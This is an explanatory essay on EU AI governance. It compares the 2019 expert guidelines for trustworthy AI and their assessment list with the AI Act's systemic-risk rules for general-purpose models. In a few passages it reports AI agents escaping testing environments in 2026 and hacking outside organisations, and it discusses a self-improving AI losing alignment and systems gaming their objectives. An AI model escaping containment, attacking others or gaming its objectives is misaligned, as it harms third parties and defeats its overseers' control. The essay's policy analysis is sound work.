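# Systemic risk in the EU's general-purpose AI rules and the 2019 requirements for trustworthy AI

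## What are the two frameworks, and where do they seem to part?

The European Union has two frameworks for judging whether artificial intelligence is safe and acceptable. The older one is a set of ethics guidelines from 2019, in which a group of outside experts listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The newer one is part of the AI Act of 2024, the EU's binding law on AI. It covers only the most capable AI models and is based on the idea of "systemic risk", which roughly means harm on a very large scale that stems from what such a model can do. A Code of Practice, published in 2025, details how the companies that make these models can comply.

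The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws and enforces some of them. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, amend and adopt its proposals. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models using powers that legally belong to the Commission. An AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can warn it about a model that may pose a systemic risk.

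### The guidelines of 2019

The European Commission set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG) in June 2018. *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) describes the group as an independent body asked to draft ethics guidelines and recommend policies and investments. A first draft of the guidelines drew more than 500 comments, and the group presented the final text in April 2019. The Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), describes trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and lists seven requirements that an AI system should meet to be considered trustworthy. It should support human agency and stay under human oversight, be technically robust and safe, protect privacy and handle data properly, be transparent, treat people fairly and without discrimination, contribute to "societal and environmental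 well-being", and have someone accountable for its results.

The group then turned the requirements into a checklist. Volunteers tried out a draft in the second half of 2019, and the final version, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, came out in July 2020, when the group's mandate ended. It is a self-assessment for developers and users of AI, who do not have to show their answers to any authority.

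None of this binds anyone. The AI Act mentions the guidelines in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law. *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a site that reproduces the Act, describes the seven requirements as "non-binding ethical principles". Its recommendation is modest: designers and users of AI models should apply the principles "when possible", and the drafters of voluntary codes of conduct should start from them. (Those codes of conduct are for AI systems. They have nothing to do with the Code of Practice, which is for general-purpose models.)

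### The AI Act and its vocabulary

Most regulators' efforts on AI consist of ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, whereas the EU chose binding rules. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It bans a few practices and places strict duties on AI systems that are "high-risk" because of where and how people use them, such as in hiring or medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, and its heaviest duties fall on models with systemic risk.

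In this law, a model is the trained core of an AI system. It needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system, according to *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different systems. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. According to guidance from the European Commission, an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually also count as a system, because it has some form of interface.

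The line between AI models and AI systems is harder to draw in practice than in theory. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that much of the terminology dates from earlier kinds of machine learning and fits today's large language models poorly. The distinction matters because the Act gives one set of duties to those who supply models and another to those who supply systems.

The Act also separates providers from deployers. Under *Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain buys the tool. The laboratory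 is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer. The tool is high-risk because of its intended purpose, meaning the use the software firm describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The laboratory's duties depend instead on what the model can do, whether or not anyone uses it for hiring.

Finally, assessing a system's properties is different from assessing its risk. An assessor can largely determine whether a system is transparent, or whether a person can overrule it, by examining the system and its documentation. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. To estimate it, the assessor also has to know who will use the system, on whom, how often, and what happens when it goes wrong. A tool that ranks job applicants has the same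 properties whether it sorts twenty people for a bakery or two million for a national employer, but the risk is very different.

Article 3 does not specify how to combine probability and severity. Multiplying them would make a 1-in-10,000 chance of harming a million people equal to the certainty of harming a hundred, but many people would reject that equivalence if a society could not recover from the larger harm.

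### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are short and abstract, and the Code of Practice adds the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, including model providers, academics and civil society organisations, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

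Signing the Code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies may show compliance by other appropriate means. The European Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, and the Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

Even so, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. EU product law has a stronger device, the "presumption of conformity". If a manufacturer follows an officially recognised technical standard, authorities must treat its product as compliant unless they can show that it is not. Signatories of the Code get no such presumption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states this explicitly and describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect". A company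 could therefore follow the Code and still, in principle, breach the Act, or it could decline to sign and be fully compliant.

### From 2018 to December 2026

European Sources Online records the stages by which the Act became law, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the dates when its parts apply. The sequence below combines these with the main dates for the guidelines, the Code and the amending law.

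| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2018 | The Commission sets up the HLEG |
| 8 April 2019 | The HLEG presents its Ethics Guidelines |
| July 2020 | The HLEG publishes its final assessment list and its mandate ends |
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its negotiating position |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its negotiating position |
| 9 December 2023 | Parliament and Council reach an informal agreement |
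| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions, first prohibitions and AI literacy duty begin to apply |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission receives and publishes the Code of Practice |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
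| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the general-purpose duties; most transparency duties for AI systems begin to apply |
| October 2026 | The Commission requests information from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material begin to apply |

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, is the amending law of July 2026. Parliament passed it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It mainly delays the duties for high-risk systems. These were due to start applying in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were many of the national authorities that would supervise them. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that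 are high-risk because of their area of use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

Several other changes matter less here. Companies no longer have to "ensure" that their staff understand AI to a sufficient level, only to take measures that support such understanding. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by a formal legal act and instead publishes its view of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office gained sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, so one supervisor will now usually oversee both a model and, for example, its maker's chatbot.

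The Omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. It did not suspend or defer them, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, and it kept the 2024 definition of systemic risk. As of December 2026, the duties on systemic risk are in force and the Commission can enforce them, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. But the duties for high-risk systems, the part of the Act closest in spirit to the 2019 list, will not apply for at least another year.

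*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, as the first test of these powers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at both companies broke out of their testing environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

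The Act may not cover these incidents, because they happened during testing and it has an exemption for research. Recital 97 exempts some models that a company uses purely for its own internal processes, except those with systemic risk, which "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". But it still excludes models that have not yet reached the market and are used only for research, development and prototyping. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on which models were running in the tests, and on whether their providers should have assessed the danger beforehand.

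### Two ways of looking at the same technology

Under the 2019 guidelines, the software firm and the supermarket chain would examine the hiring tool itself. They would ask whether a recruiter can overrule its ranking, whether it treats men and women alike, and whether a rejected applicant can find out why they were rejected. Under the systemic-risk rules, the laboratory has to ask about the model underneath the tool, including whether it could give real help to someone planning a large cyberattack and whether the people who run it could lose the ability to direct it or shut it down.

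The HLEG's requirements seem to concern the properties of systems and the Act's rules the risks of models, but the two overlap. The HLEG's list includes "societal and environmental well-being", which is hardly a property of a system in the way that transparency is, since it depends on what the system does to the world around it. And the Act identifies models with systemic risk by their capabilities, which are properties.

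Did large-scale harm to society and the loss of human control over a model need their own legal category? Or could they have been covered by a list of properties that every AI system must have, perhaps a longer one than the 2019 list?

| | Ethics Guidelines (2019) | Systemic-risk rules of the AI Act (2024), with the Code of Practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Object assessed | An AI system | A general-purpose AI model |
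| Trigger | None; the guidelines are open to any AI system | Capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations |
| Duty | Check the system against seven requirements | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure |
| Legal force | Not binding | The Act is binding, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales; the Code is voluntary |

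## What do the seven requirements ask, and of what?

The ethics guidelines of April 2019 have three chapters, which go from abstract to concrete. The first draws four principles from EU and international human rights law: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people should be able to find out how a system works and why it reached a decision. The second derives the seven requirements from these principles, and the third turns the requirements into questions for the people who build and use AI.

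The HLEG calls AI trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness here is both technical and social, because a system built with good intentions can still cause accidental harm. The first draft had only two components, one of which combined legal and ethical duties. According to Smuha, who coordinated the group, commenters complained that this blurred ethics and law and could help companies use ethical promises to fend off regulation. A small legal task force then separated the two. The final guidelines assume lawfulness and give advice on making AI ethical and robust.

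The requirements apply to AI systems, but the HLEG interpreted "system" broadly. Some critics had objected that trust makes sense only between people. The group responded by extending trustworthiness to everyone who develops, deploys or uses a system, throughout its life. A sound algorithm used carelessly by an employer would therefore not count as trustworthy.

### The requirements and their parts

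The table lists the parts of each requirement, as Smuha gives them, and the main tasks that follow for developers and deployers.

| Requirement | Parts | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights; human agency; human oversight | Help people make informed decisions, guard against over-reliance, make sure a person can step in |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack; fallback plan and general safety; accuracy; reliability and reproducibility | Test for faults, attacks and misuse, monitor accuracy, prepare for failure |
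| Privacy and data governance | Respect for privacy; quality and integrity of data; access to data | Protect personal data, check its quality, limit who can see it |
| Transparency | Traceability; explainability; communication | Record how the system reaches its results, explain them, tell people they are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Unfair bias; accessible and universal design; involvement of stakeholders | Test for bias, make the system usable for people with disabilities, consult those it affects |
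| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability; social impact; society and democracy | Estimate energy use, consult workers, consider effects on institutions and elections |
| Accountability | Auditability; minimising and reporting negative impact; trade-offs; redress | Allow audits, protect people who report problems, document hard choices, offer a remedy |

All seven requirements are equally important, and how they apply depends on the context. They can also conflict. Commenters on the draft wanted guidance for such cases, so the HLEG added a section on trade-offs. Developers should weigh the interests at stake and document their reasoning. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and cannot be traded off. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system "should not proceed in that form". This is the closest the guidelines come to a prohibition, and the developer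 decides when it applies.

### From requirements to questions

The HLEG was reluctant to publish its questions untested, but the deadline left no time for trials, so it proposed a pilot. This ran in late 2019 and involved more than 350 stakeholders, as Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham note in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023). The pilot led to *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2020), or ALTAI.

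The HLEG recommends that a mixed team, including developers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and the staff who will work with the system, fill in the list. Before going through the requirements one by one, the team should assess the system's effect on fundamental rights, such as non-discrimination and freedom of expression. Some questions are simple to answer, such as "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" (roughly, whether anyone attacked it on purpose to find its weaknesses). Others require a forecast, such as "Could the AI system create the risk of de-skilling of the workforce?" The broadest is "Could the AI system have a negative impact on society at large or democracy?"

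Most of the questions begin with "Did you" and concern the organisation's conduct, such as whether it trained its staff, consulted trade unions, or considered setting up an ethics board. So the HLEG's list covers an organisation's procedures as well as the properties of its system.

An online version of ALTAI produces a spider diagram with a score for each requirement, along with recommendations. Barry O'Sullivan, the HLEG's vice-chair, developed this version with a team at the Insight Centre for Data Analytics in Cork. Radclyffe and colleagues note that users cannot see how much each answer counts. They also expected a missing or poor fundamental rights assessment to lower the scores considerably, but it does not. The recommendations can also be incomplete. In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*, a team used the tool on an industrial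 AI system that scored lower on human agency and on societal well-being than on the other five requirements, but the tool gave no recommendations for either.

ALTAI also has no pass mark. A developer should choose a definition of fairness, consider alternatives and measure the result, but ALTAI sets no limit on the acceptable gap between groups. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that critics have faulted ALTAI for lacking an assessment criterion. According to *E-LENS* (2025), most of the questions are simple yes/no checks. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which counts 63 questions, argues that a yes or no is not enough and that designers have to justify the safeguards they chose. However, the list allows answers without that justification, which give an outsider little to check.

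ALTAI also has no procedure for adding up risk, so the developer ends up with seven scores and no rule for whether excellent privacy can make up for poor oversight. ALTAI encourages independent audits, but the organisation that fills it in assesses its own system. The HLEG states in a disclaimer that it does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the requirements.

Much of this is defensible for a voluntary tool. The HLEG wanted to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and no single accuracy threshold would suit both a music recommender and a surgical robot. It expected organisations to pick the relevant questions and add their own. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, did this for a driver-assistance system under development. Because they knew what the system was for, they were able to judge that most of the list applied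 and that they could disregard specific parts on human agency and transparency. They also recommended separate versions for different fields and different stages of a system's life.

### A hiring tool under the seven requirements

In the earlier example, a software firm built a tool that ranks job applicants and a supermarket chain bought it. ALTAI does not prescribe what evidence the two companies should produce. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* matches ALTAI's requirements to documents and design features that could serve as evidence in medicine, such as override functions, penetration-test reports and data logs, and the same can be done for hiring.

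To meet the requirement for human agency and oversight, the software firm would have to show that recruiters can overrule the ranking and know that a machine produced it. It is harder to rule out that recruiters rely on the ranking too much. A recruiter who could overrule it but never does provides little oversight, so the supermarket chain should record how often its recruiters depart from the ranking. The chain also needs training records and a way to switch the tool off and sort applications by hand.

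For technical robustness, the firm should test the tool on jobs, languages and CV formats that were rare in the training data. It should also have someone try to trick the tool, for instance by hiding keywords in white text on a white page. Test reports, accuracy figures over time and a written procedure for low-confidence rankings would serve as evidence.

For privacy, the evidence would include a data protection impact assessment, a log of who opened applicants' files, and proof that the tool collects no unnecessary data, such as photographs. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already makes some of this compulsory, so the privacy requirement adds less than the others do.

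For transparency, the firm needs logs that link each ranking to the data and model version behind it. Applicants should know that the chain uses AI, and rejected applicants should get a reason they can contest, such as too little experience with stock management. ALTAI includes a question on whether the organisation surveys users to see if they understand the system's decisions, so the chain could survey its recruiters. When a model is too opaque to explain fully, the HLEG accepts substitutes such as traceability and audits.

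Fairness has to be measured, and different measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the tool puts forward 400 men and 300 women. That is 40% of the men and 30% of the women, which looks unfair. But if 500 of the men and 375 of the women were qualified, and the tool put forward only qualified applicants, it found the same share of them in each group, 80%. To satisfy ALTAI, the firm should record which definition of fairness it chose, which others it considered, and whether it consulted the groups affected. It could do all this and still choose the definition that makes the tool look fairer. The requirement also covers accessibility, so a blind applicant should be able to complete the application with a screen reader.

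For societal and environmental well-being, the chain could show an estimate of the tool's energy use, minutes of meetings with staff representatives, and a plan for recruiters to keep practising their own judgement. The effect on society at large is harder to assess. If most large employers in a region buy the same tool, an applicant it wrongly ranks low may be rejected by all of them, but the chain sees only its own applicants. The software firm knows which employers use the tool, so it could notice the problem more easily.

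Accountability requires an outside auditor's report, or at least the records an auditor would need. It also requires a channel for complaints and a way to correct wrongful rejections. The firm should also document its trade-offs. For example, it needs data on applicants' ethnicity to test the tool for ethnic bias, but the privacy requirement gives it a reason not to collect that data.

### Passages that reach beyond a single system

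Apart from a contested paragraph on long-term concerns, the guidelines address effects beyond the individual product in a few places. The HLEG introduces its requirements as covering "systemic, individual and societal aspects", but does not define "systemic". ALTAI's introduction to the sixth requirement is stronger. It states that AI systems should benefit future generations as well as people alive today, and must not undermine democratic processes or "pose a systemic threat to society at large". The questions that follow are much weaker. Developers have to consider whether the system could harm society or democracy and whether they took steps to prevent this, but they are not told how large a harm would count or how to look for it.

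Under technical robustness, the guidelines say developers should consider unintended applications of a system, including dual-use ones, and abuse by malicious actors. A dual-use technology can be used for harmful as well as beneficial ends. ALTAI includes a related question on whether the developer assessed the risk of malicious use.

One sentence in the same requirement is close to the logic of the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. It makes the safety measures a system needs depend on the size of the risk it poses, which in turn depends on the system's capabilities. Read literally, this means a more capable system may need stronger safeguards even if nobody has yet put it to a dangerous use. But the guidelines do not measure capability or set a level at which the stronger safeguards begin. By the time of ALTAI, the HLEG had shifted its emphasis to use, telling developers to define risk levels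 "in each specific use case".

One question in ALTAI was early in addressing the danger that a system learns "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". For example, a hiring tool scored on how quickly it fills vacancies might learn to favour applicants desperate enough to accept at once. However, ALTAI raises this only for systems that keep learning while in use, so a developer whose model learns such a method during training and then stays fixed would skip the question.

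### When the object is a model with no fixed use

The laboratory that trained the hiring tool's language model could try to apply the seven requirements to the model itself. The laboratory sells thousands of firms access to the model and does not know how most of them will use it.

Many of the questions still apply to a model. The laboratory can secure it against attack, have outsiders try to break it, document its training data, check whether it leaks personal information and estimate the energy used in training. Researchers have also turned some of the requirements into standard tests. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) translates the AI Act's principles, which closely resemble the HLEG's list, into technical requirements for language models and matches these to existing benchmarks. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) reports that the resulting suite has about 27 benchmarks,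 and that none of the 12 models tested fully complied. However, *COMPL-AI Framework* reports serious shortcomings in the benchmarks as well as the models, and the suite has no technical requirement for human agency.

That gap exists partly because the laboratory controls neither the software firm's interface nor the supermarket chain's staffing, which determine whether a person can overrule the hiring tool. It also cannot consult the workers whom the model will affect or offer redress to a rejected applicant, because it does not know who they are. It cannot explain why the chain rejected someone, since the model's output was only one factor in the decision. Even the accuracy questions are written for a known setting. One is whether the data is "representative of the environment the system will be deployed in", but a general-purpose model has no single deployment environment.

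The problem is most serious for fairness. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) examines the usual technical definitions of fairness, which researchers developed for narrow tasks such as predicting loan defaults. It argues that a general-purpose language model cannot meet them across all its uses, because fairness requires something different for each combination of population and task. Fairness also "does not compose", meaning that a system built from components that each pass a fairness test can still fail one. The argument applies to strict, mathematical definitions, and developers can still run useful tests of bias in particular settings. But it does mean that the laboratory cannot certify its model as fair once for every customer.

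The laboratory could list the uses it foresees and assess each one separately. That would be a reasonable way to apply ALTAI to a model with a handful of main uses, but any such list will be incomplete for a model that customers in dozens of countries use for tutoring, legal drafting, programming and hiring. The idea of trustworthiness raises the same difficulty. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that draws on the HLEG's list among others, describes trustworthiness in terms of whether reliance on a system is justified "for its intended use".

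Questions about misuse depend much less on an intended use. The laboratory doesn't need to know anything about supermarkets or recruiters to investigate whether its model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the model's broad abilities make the question more pressing. Yet ALTAI covers such malicious use in a line or two. A laboratory could truthfully say it had assessed the risk after either an afternoon's discussion or six months of testing by outside specialists.

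## What did the 2019 experts decide about catastrophic and long-term risk?

None of the seven requirements deals with an AI system that escapes human control altogether. The HLEG discussed that possibility at length, and the first draft of its guidelines had a section on it. But the members never agreed whether it was a real risk, and the final text has only a short paragraph and a footnote on it.

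### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has ten requirements instead of seven. A separate section on "critical concerns" comes before them. Four of the concerns relate to particular uses of AI: identifying people without their consent, systems that hide that they are machines, scoring citizens on their moral character, and weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Section 5.5 covers a fifth, "potential longer-term concerns". The group warned that its members had not agreed on how worrying any of the five were. It also warned that section 5.5 was "highly controversial", and asked the public for comments.

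In section 5.5, the HLEG said that AI in 2018 worked only within single domains and needed engineers to specify its targets, but that it could identify more serious dangers further ahead. It called these dangers speculative and thought their probability might be very low, but the harm could in some cases be very high. It therefore wanted people to keep them in mind and invest in learning more about them.

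The draft gives three examples and explains each in a footnote. Artificial consciousness could cause machines a great deal of suffering, and some of them might then need rights. Artificial moral agents, which would make and act on their own moral judgements, could weaken human responsibility. The third example is a self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's that builds ever more powerful successors without supervision. According to its footnote, such an AGI "might lose alignment with human values, even if its designers carefully implemented them", because nothing guarantees that goals survive this process. If each generation had a 99% chance of passing on its goals intact, the goals would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred generations.

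This is a form of loss of control, and lawmakers came back to alignment in the AI Act's recitals in 2024. However, the draft describes only one way to lose control, through a system that redesigns itself, and the footnote adds that this does not yet apply to existing AI. An AI agent can break out of a test environment without first building a successor, as agents at OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026.

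Section 5.5 also leaves out people who deliberately use AI to cause mass casualties. Among the critical concerns, the passage on autonomous weapons comes closest to describing a near-term catastrophe. It mentions an uncontrollable arms race and military settings where people give up almost all control. Otherwise, the draft treats catastrophic risk as something for the distant future. Grouping the three examples together may have weakened the case further, since a reader who found conscious machines far-fetched could easily dismiss the other two.

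### What remained in April 2019

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | In the first chapter, before the requirements | In a closing section of examples, after the assessment list |
| Examples of long-term risks | In the main text | In a footnote |
| How an AI might lose alignment | A footnote explains it | No explanation |
| Disagreement | The HLEG states that its members did not agree | The footnote notes that some see these as long-term risks and many others think them unrealistic |
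| Recommended action | Keep the risks in view and invest in reducing uncertainty | Assess the topics regularly |

The final paragraph still refers to "black swans", events so rare that nobody may ever have observed one. But the HLEG asked for regular assessment, which is a weaker request than investment. Regular assessment could mean a funded research programme or one meeting a year, and the HLEG did not assign it to anyone.

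The final guidelines kept the short paragraph on long-term risks in the main text but dropped the explanation of how an AI could slip out of human control. A developer who read only them would learn that some experts worry about superintelligence, but not why. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, overstates the cut when it says that the section "disappeared completely" and that only a footnote was left.

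Even the draft guidelines only proposed research into the danger of losing control of AI. Their ten requirements, which were for people building and using AI systems, did not cover that danger. So the members who defended section 5.5 were trying to keep a warning in the guidelines, and the final list would have had seven requirements even if the section had stayed.

### Why the members disagreed

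Smuha, the group's coordinator, recalls that the group discussed no other point as much as AGI and artificial moral agents. Members debated them until the last hour of the last meeting, in March 2019. Public comments on the draft were just as divided. Sabine Köszegi, a member from the Vienna University of Technology, described the group's discussions in general as "intense, difficult and at times emotional".

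The HLEG's rules called for decisions by consensus, with a vote only if the members could not agree. According to Smuha, consensus prevented any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. It probably also favoured those who wanted to remove section 5.5, because a group that needs everyone's agreement can more easily cut a disputed passage than keep it. Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members, report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in the document.

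All the members signed, and none used their right to write a dissenting opinion. But the first page of the guidelines says that members do not necessarily agree with every statement, so their signatures show only that they accepted the document as a whole, not that they had settled the question.

Smuha writes that on the most controversial points, including AGI, the dividing lines within the HLEG often did not match the stakeholder groups. The reported threats to withdraw fit her account, since Dignum and Floridi are academics, as is Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and HLEG member who defended the section. Companies still had more members than academia or civil society. Slides by Metzinger (2019) list 23 people from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Klöver and Fanta include lobbying associations and count 26 industry representatives, half the HLEG.

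The HLEG also had people who knew the subject to draw on. Jaan Tallinn, one of the 52 experts, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at the University of Cambridge. According to CSER, two of its staff, Haydn Belfield and Shahar Avin, also advised the group.

According to Smuha, most members accepted that assessing long-term risks was important, but they disagreed about whether AGI and artificial moral agents counted as such risks. The final document therefore keeps the assessment in the main text and puts the disputed examples in the footnote. This was a workable compromise for a group that had to finish within weeks, but it called for regular assessments without settling which risks to assess.

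### The case for and against section 5.5

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, was among the sceptics. In its *Recommendations to the EU High Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it called the long-term concerns "closer to science fiction than science" and wanted the HLEG to remove them. It quoted Max Versace, the head of an AI company, who thought an AI scientist was as likely to build Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, as someone was to build the space station from Lego by accident. If the section stayed, the Center wanted a similar one on the long-term benefits of AI. It also feared that a negative tone would slow the adoption of AI in Europe and discourage students from careers in the field.

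Another objection is that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as those a biased algorithm turns down for a job or a loan. This matters here because the experts had nine months to write the document and companies could choose whether to follow it. The Center did not share this worry and thought the draft exaggerated the present harms too.

The section's defenders based their case on how much was at stake. Klöver and Fanta report that Metzinger, too, considered the scenarios very unlikely but thought it wrong to ignore them. Both sides therefore agreed that the probability was low, but disagreed about what to do when nobody can estimate how low. Suppose a disaster would kill 450 million people, roughly the population of the EU. If its probability is 1 in 1,000, the expected number of deaths is 450,000. If it is 1 in a billion, the expected number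 is less than one. The first probability would justify a large effort and the second almost none, and in 2019 nobody could show which was nearer the truth. In a footnote to the draft, the High-Level Expert Group on AI even wrote that science cannot calculate the probability of a black swan.

The draft proposed investing in reducing the uncertainty about these risks, which makes sense even without an estimate of them. Research costs little compared with the possible harm, and it could also have shown that the fears were groundless. Sceptics can argue for leaving such risks out because any estimate would be a guess, but they had a better argument about the particular examples. In 2018 there was little evidence about any of the three, and engineers could not act on a footnote about conscious machines.

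The section's description of AI as working only within single domains went out of date within a few years, as general-purpose models spread. Regular assessments should have picked up this kind of change, although it does not prove that an AI will redesign itself and lose its values in the process.

### Red lines and "ethics washing"

Metzinger's best-known complaint is about "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. He told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining them. They held several workshops and proposed banning research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated facial identification and covert AI systems. These correspond closely to the first four critical concerns in the draft. Industry representatives then pushed to delete the term "red lines", and neither it nor "non-negotiable"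 appears in the final guidelines. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, who declined to comment to the journalists.

The guidelines lost the red lines and most of section 5.5 at about the same time. By these accounts, industry led the campaign against the red lines, while academics were prominent among those who objected to the long-term concerns.

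The final text still treats some rights as absolute, so Metzinger's conclusion that it no longer contained any non-negotiable principles is not literally true. But developers must judge when a system violates those rights, whereas a red line would have specified the forbidden use in advance.

He publicly criticized the guidelines as soon as they came out. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* reproduces parts of his article for the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, in which he called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and accused them of ignoring long-term risks. He also called them a compromise he was not proud of, but said they were still the best in the world on the subject. He used "ethics washing" to mean that companies hold ethical debates to delay or prevent binding laws.

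The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on passages left out of the final text, shared Metzinger's disappointment. In an interview with the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger suggested that academic philosophy was perhaps also at fault for reacting too slowly in the field of ethics.

Smuha defended the group against critics who objected that its guidelines were not binding. She considered the criticism misplaced, or at least directed at the wrong body, because the Commission had explicitly asked for non-binding guidelines and expert groups cannot make law. She also pointed out that many EU laws already applied to AI and that the group was preparing a second report with advice on new rules.

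The HLEG's mandate was to write a voluntary document, which is a fair answer to anyone who expected it to legislate. It does not answer Metzinger's complaint about the red lines, because the experts could still have written in a voluntary document that nobody should build a certain kind of system. The mandate also does not explain the cut to section 5.5, since the draft was equally voluntary and included an explanation of the danger.

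### What happened to the paragraph afterwards

The second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, was for EU institutions and member states and could have gone further. According to Smuha, the HLEG called for exploring binding rules on the "critical concerns" in the guidelines. The group also wanted policymakers to consider mandatory traceability, auditability and advance oversight for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives.

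The long-term paragraph is one of the critical concerns, so this call formally covers it. But Smuha's examples are about AI systems identifying themselves as AI, surveillance, citizen scoring and the right to information about government decisions, which follow up the concerns about present uses of AI. None of them would require anyone to study self-improving AI or test whether a model could escape control.

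The assessment list, ALTAI, does not cover the paragraph's long-term concerns either. Its questions follow the seven requirements, which did not include them. None of the questions is about AGI or an AI that builds its own successors. The closest is about systems that learn unusual ways of scoring well on their objectives.

The guidelines were not binding, but the paragraph's placement still mattered in practice because questions were attached to the requirements and not to the long-term concerns. When the HLEG's mandate ended in July 2020, it had no successor to carry out the regular assessments.

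By then the Commission had already published its White Paper on AI, in February 2020, without waiting for the HLEG's final results. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and his fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh complained that the group had no direct input into the White Paper and learned of it from the press. They called the group's few ethicists "nothing but a fig leaf". The European Commission states, however, that trustworthiness and the seven requirements guided its next legislative steps on AI.

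## How did the requirements become risk-based product law?

The HLEG wrote its seven requirements as voluntary guidance for every AI system. In April 2021 the Commission proposed a law that would make most of them compulsory, but only for systems with certain uses. A system's risk had originally affected how strictly the requirements should be applied, but by then the Commission was using it to decide whether they applied at all.

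### From all AI systems to some

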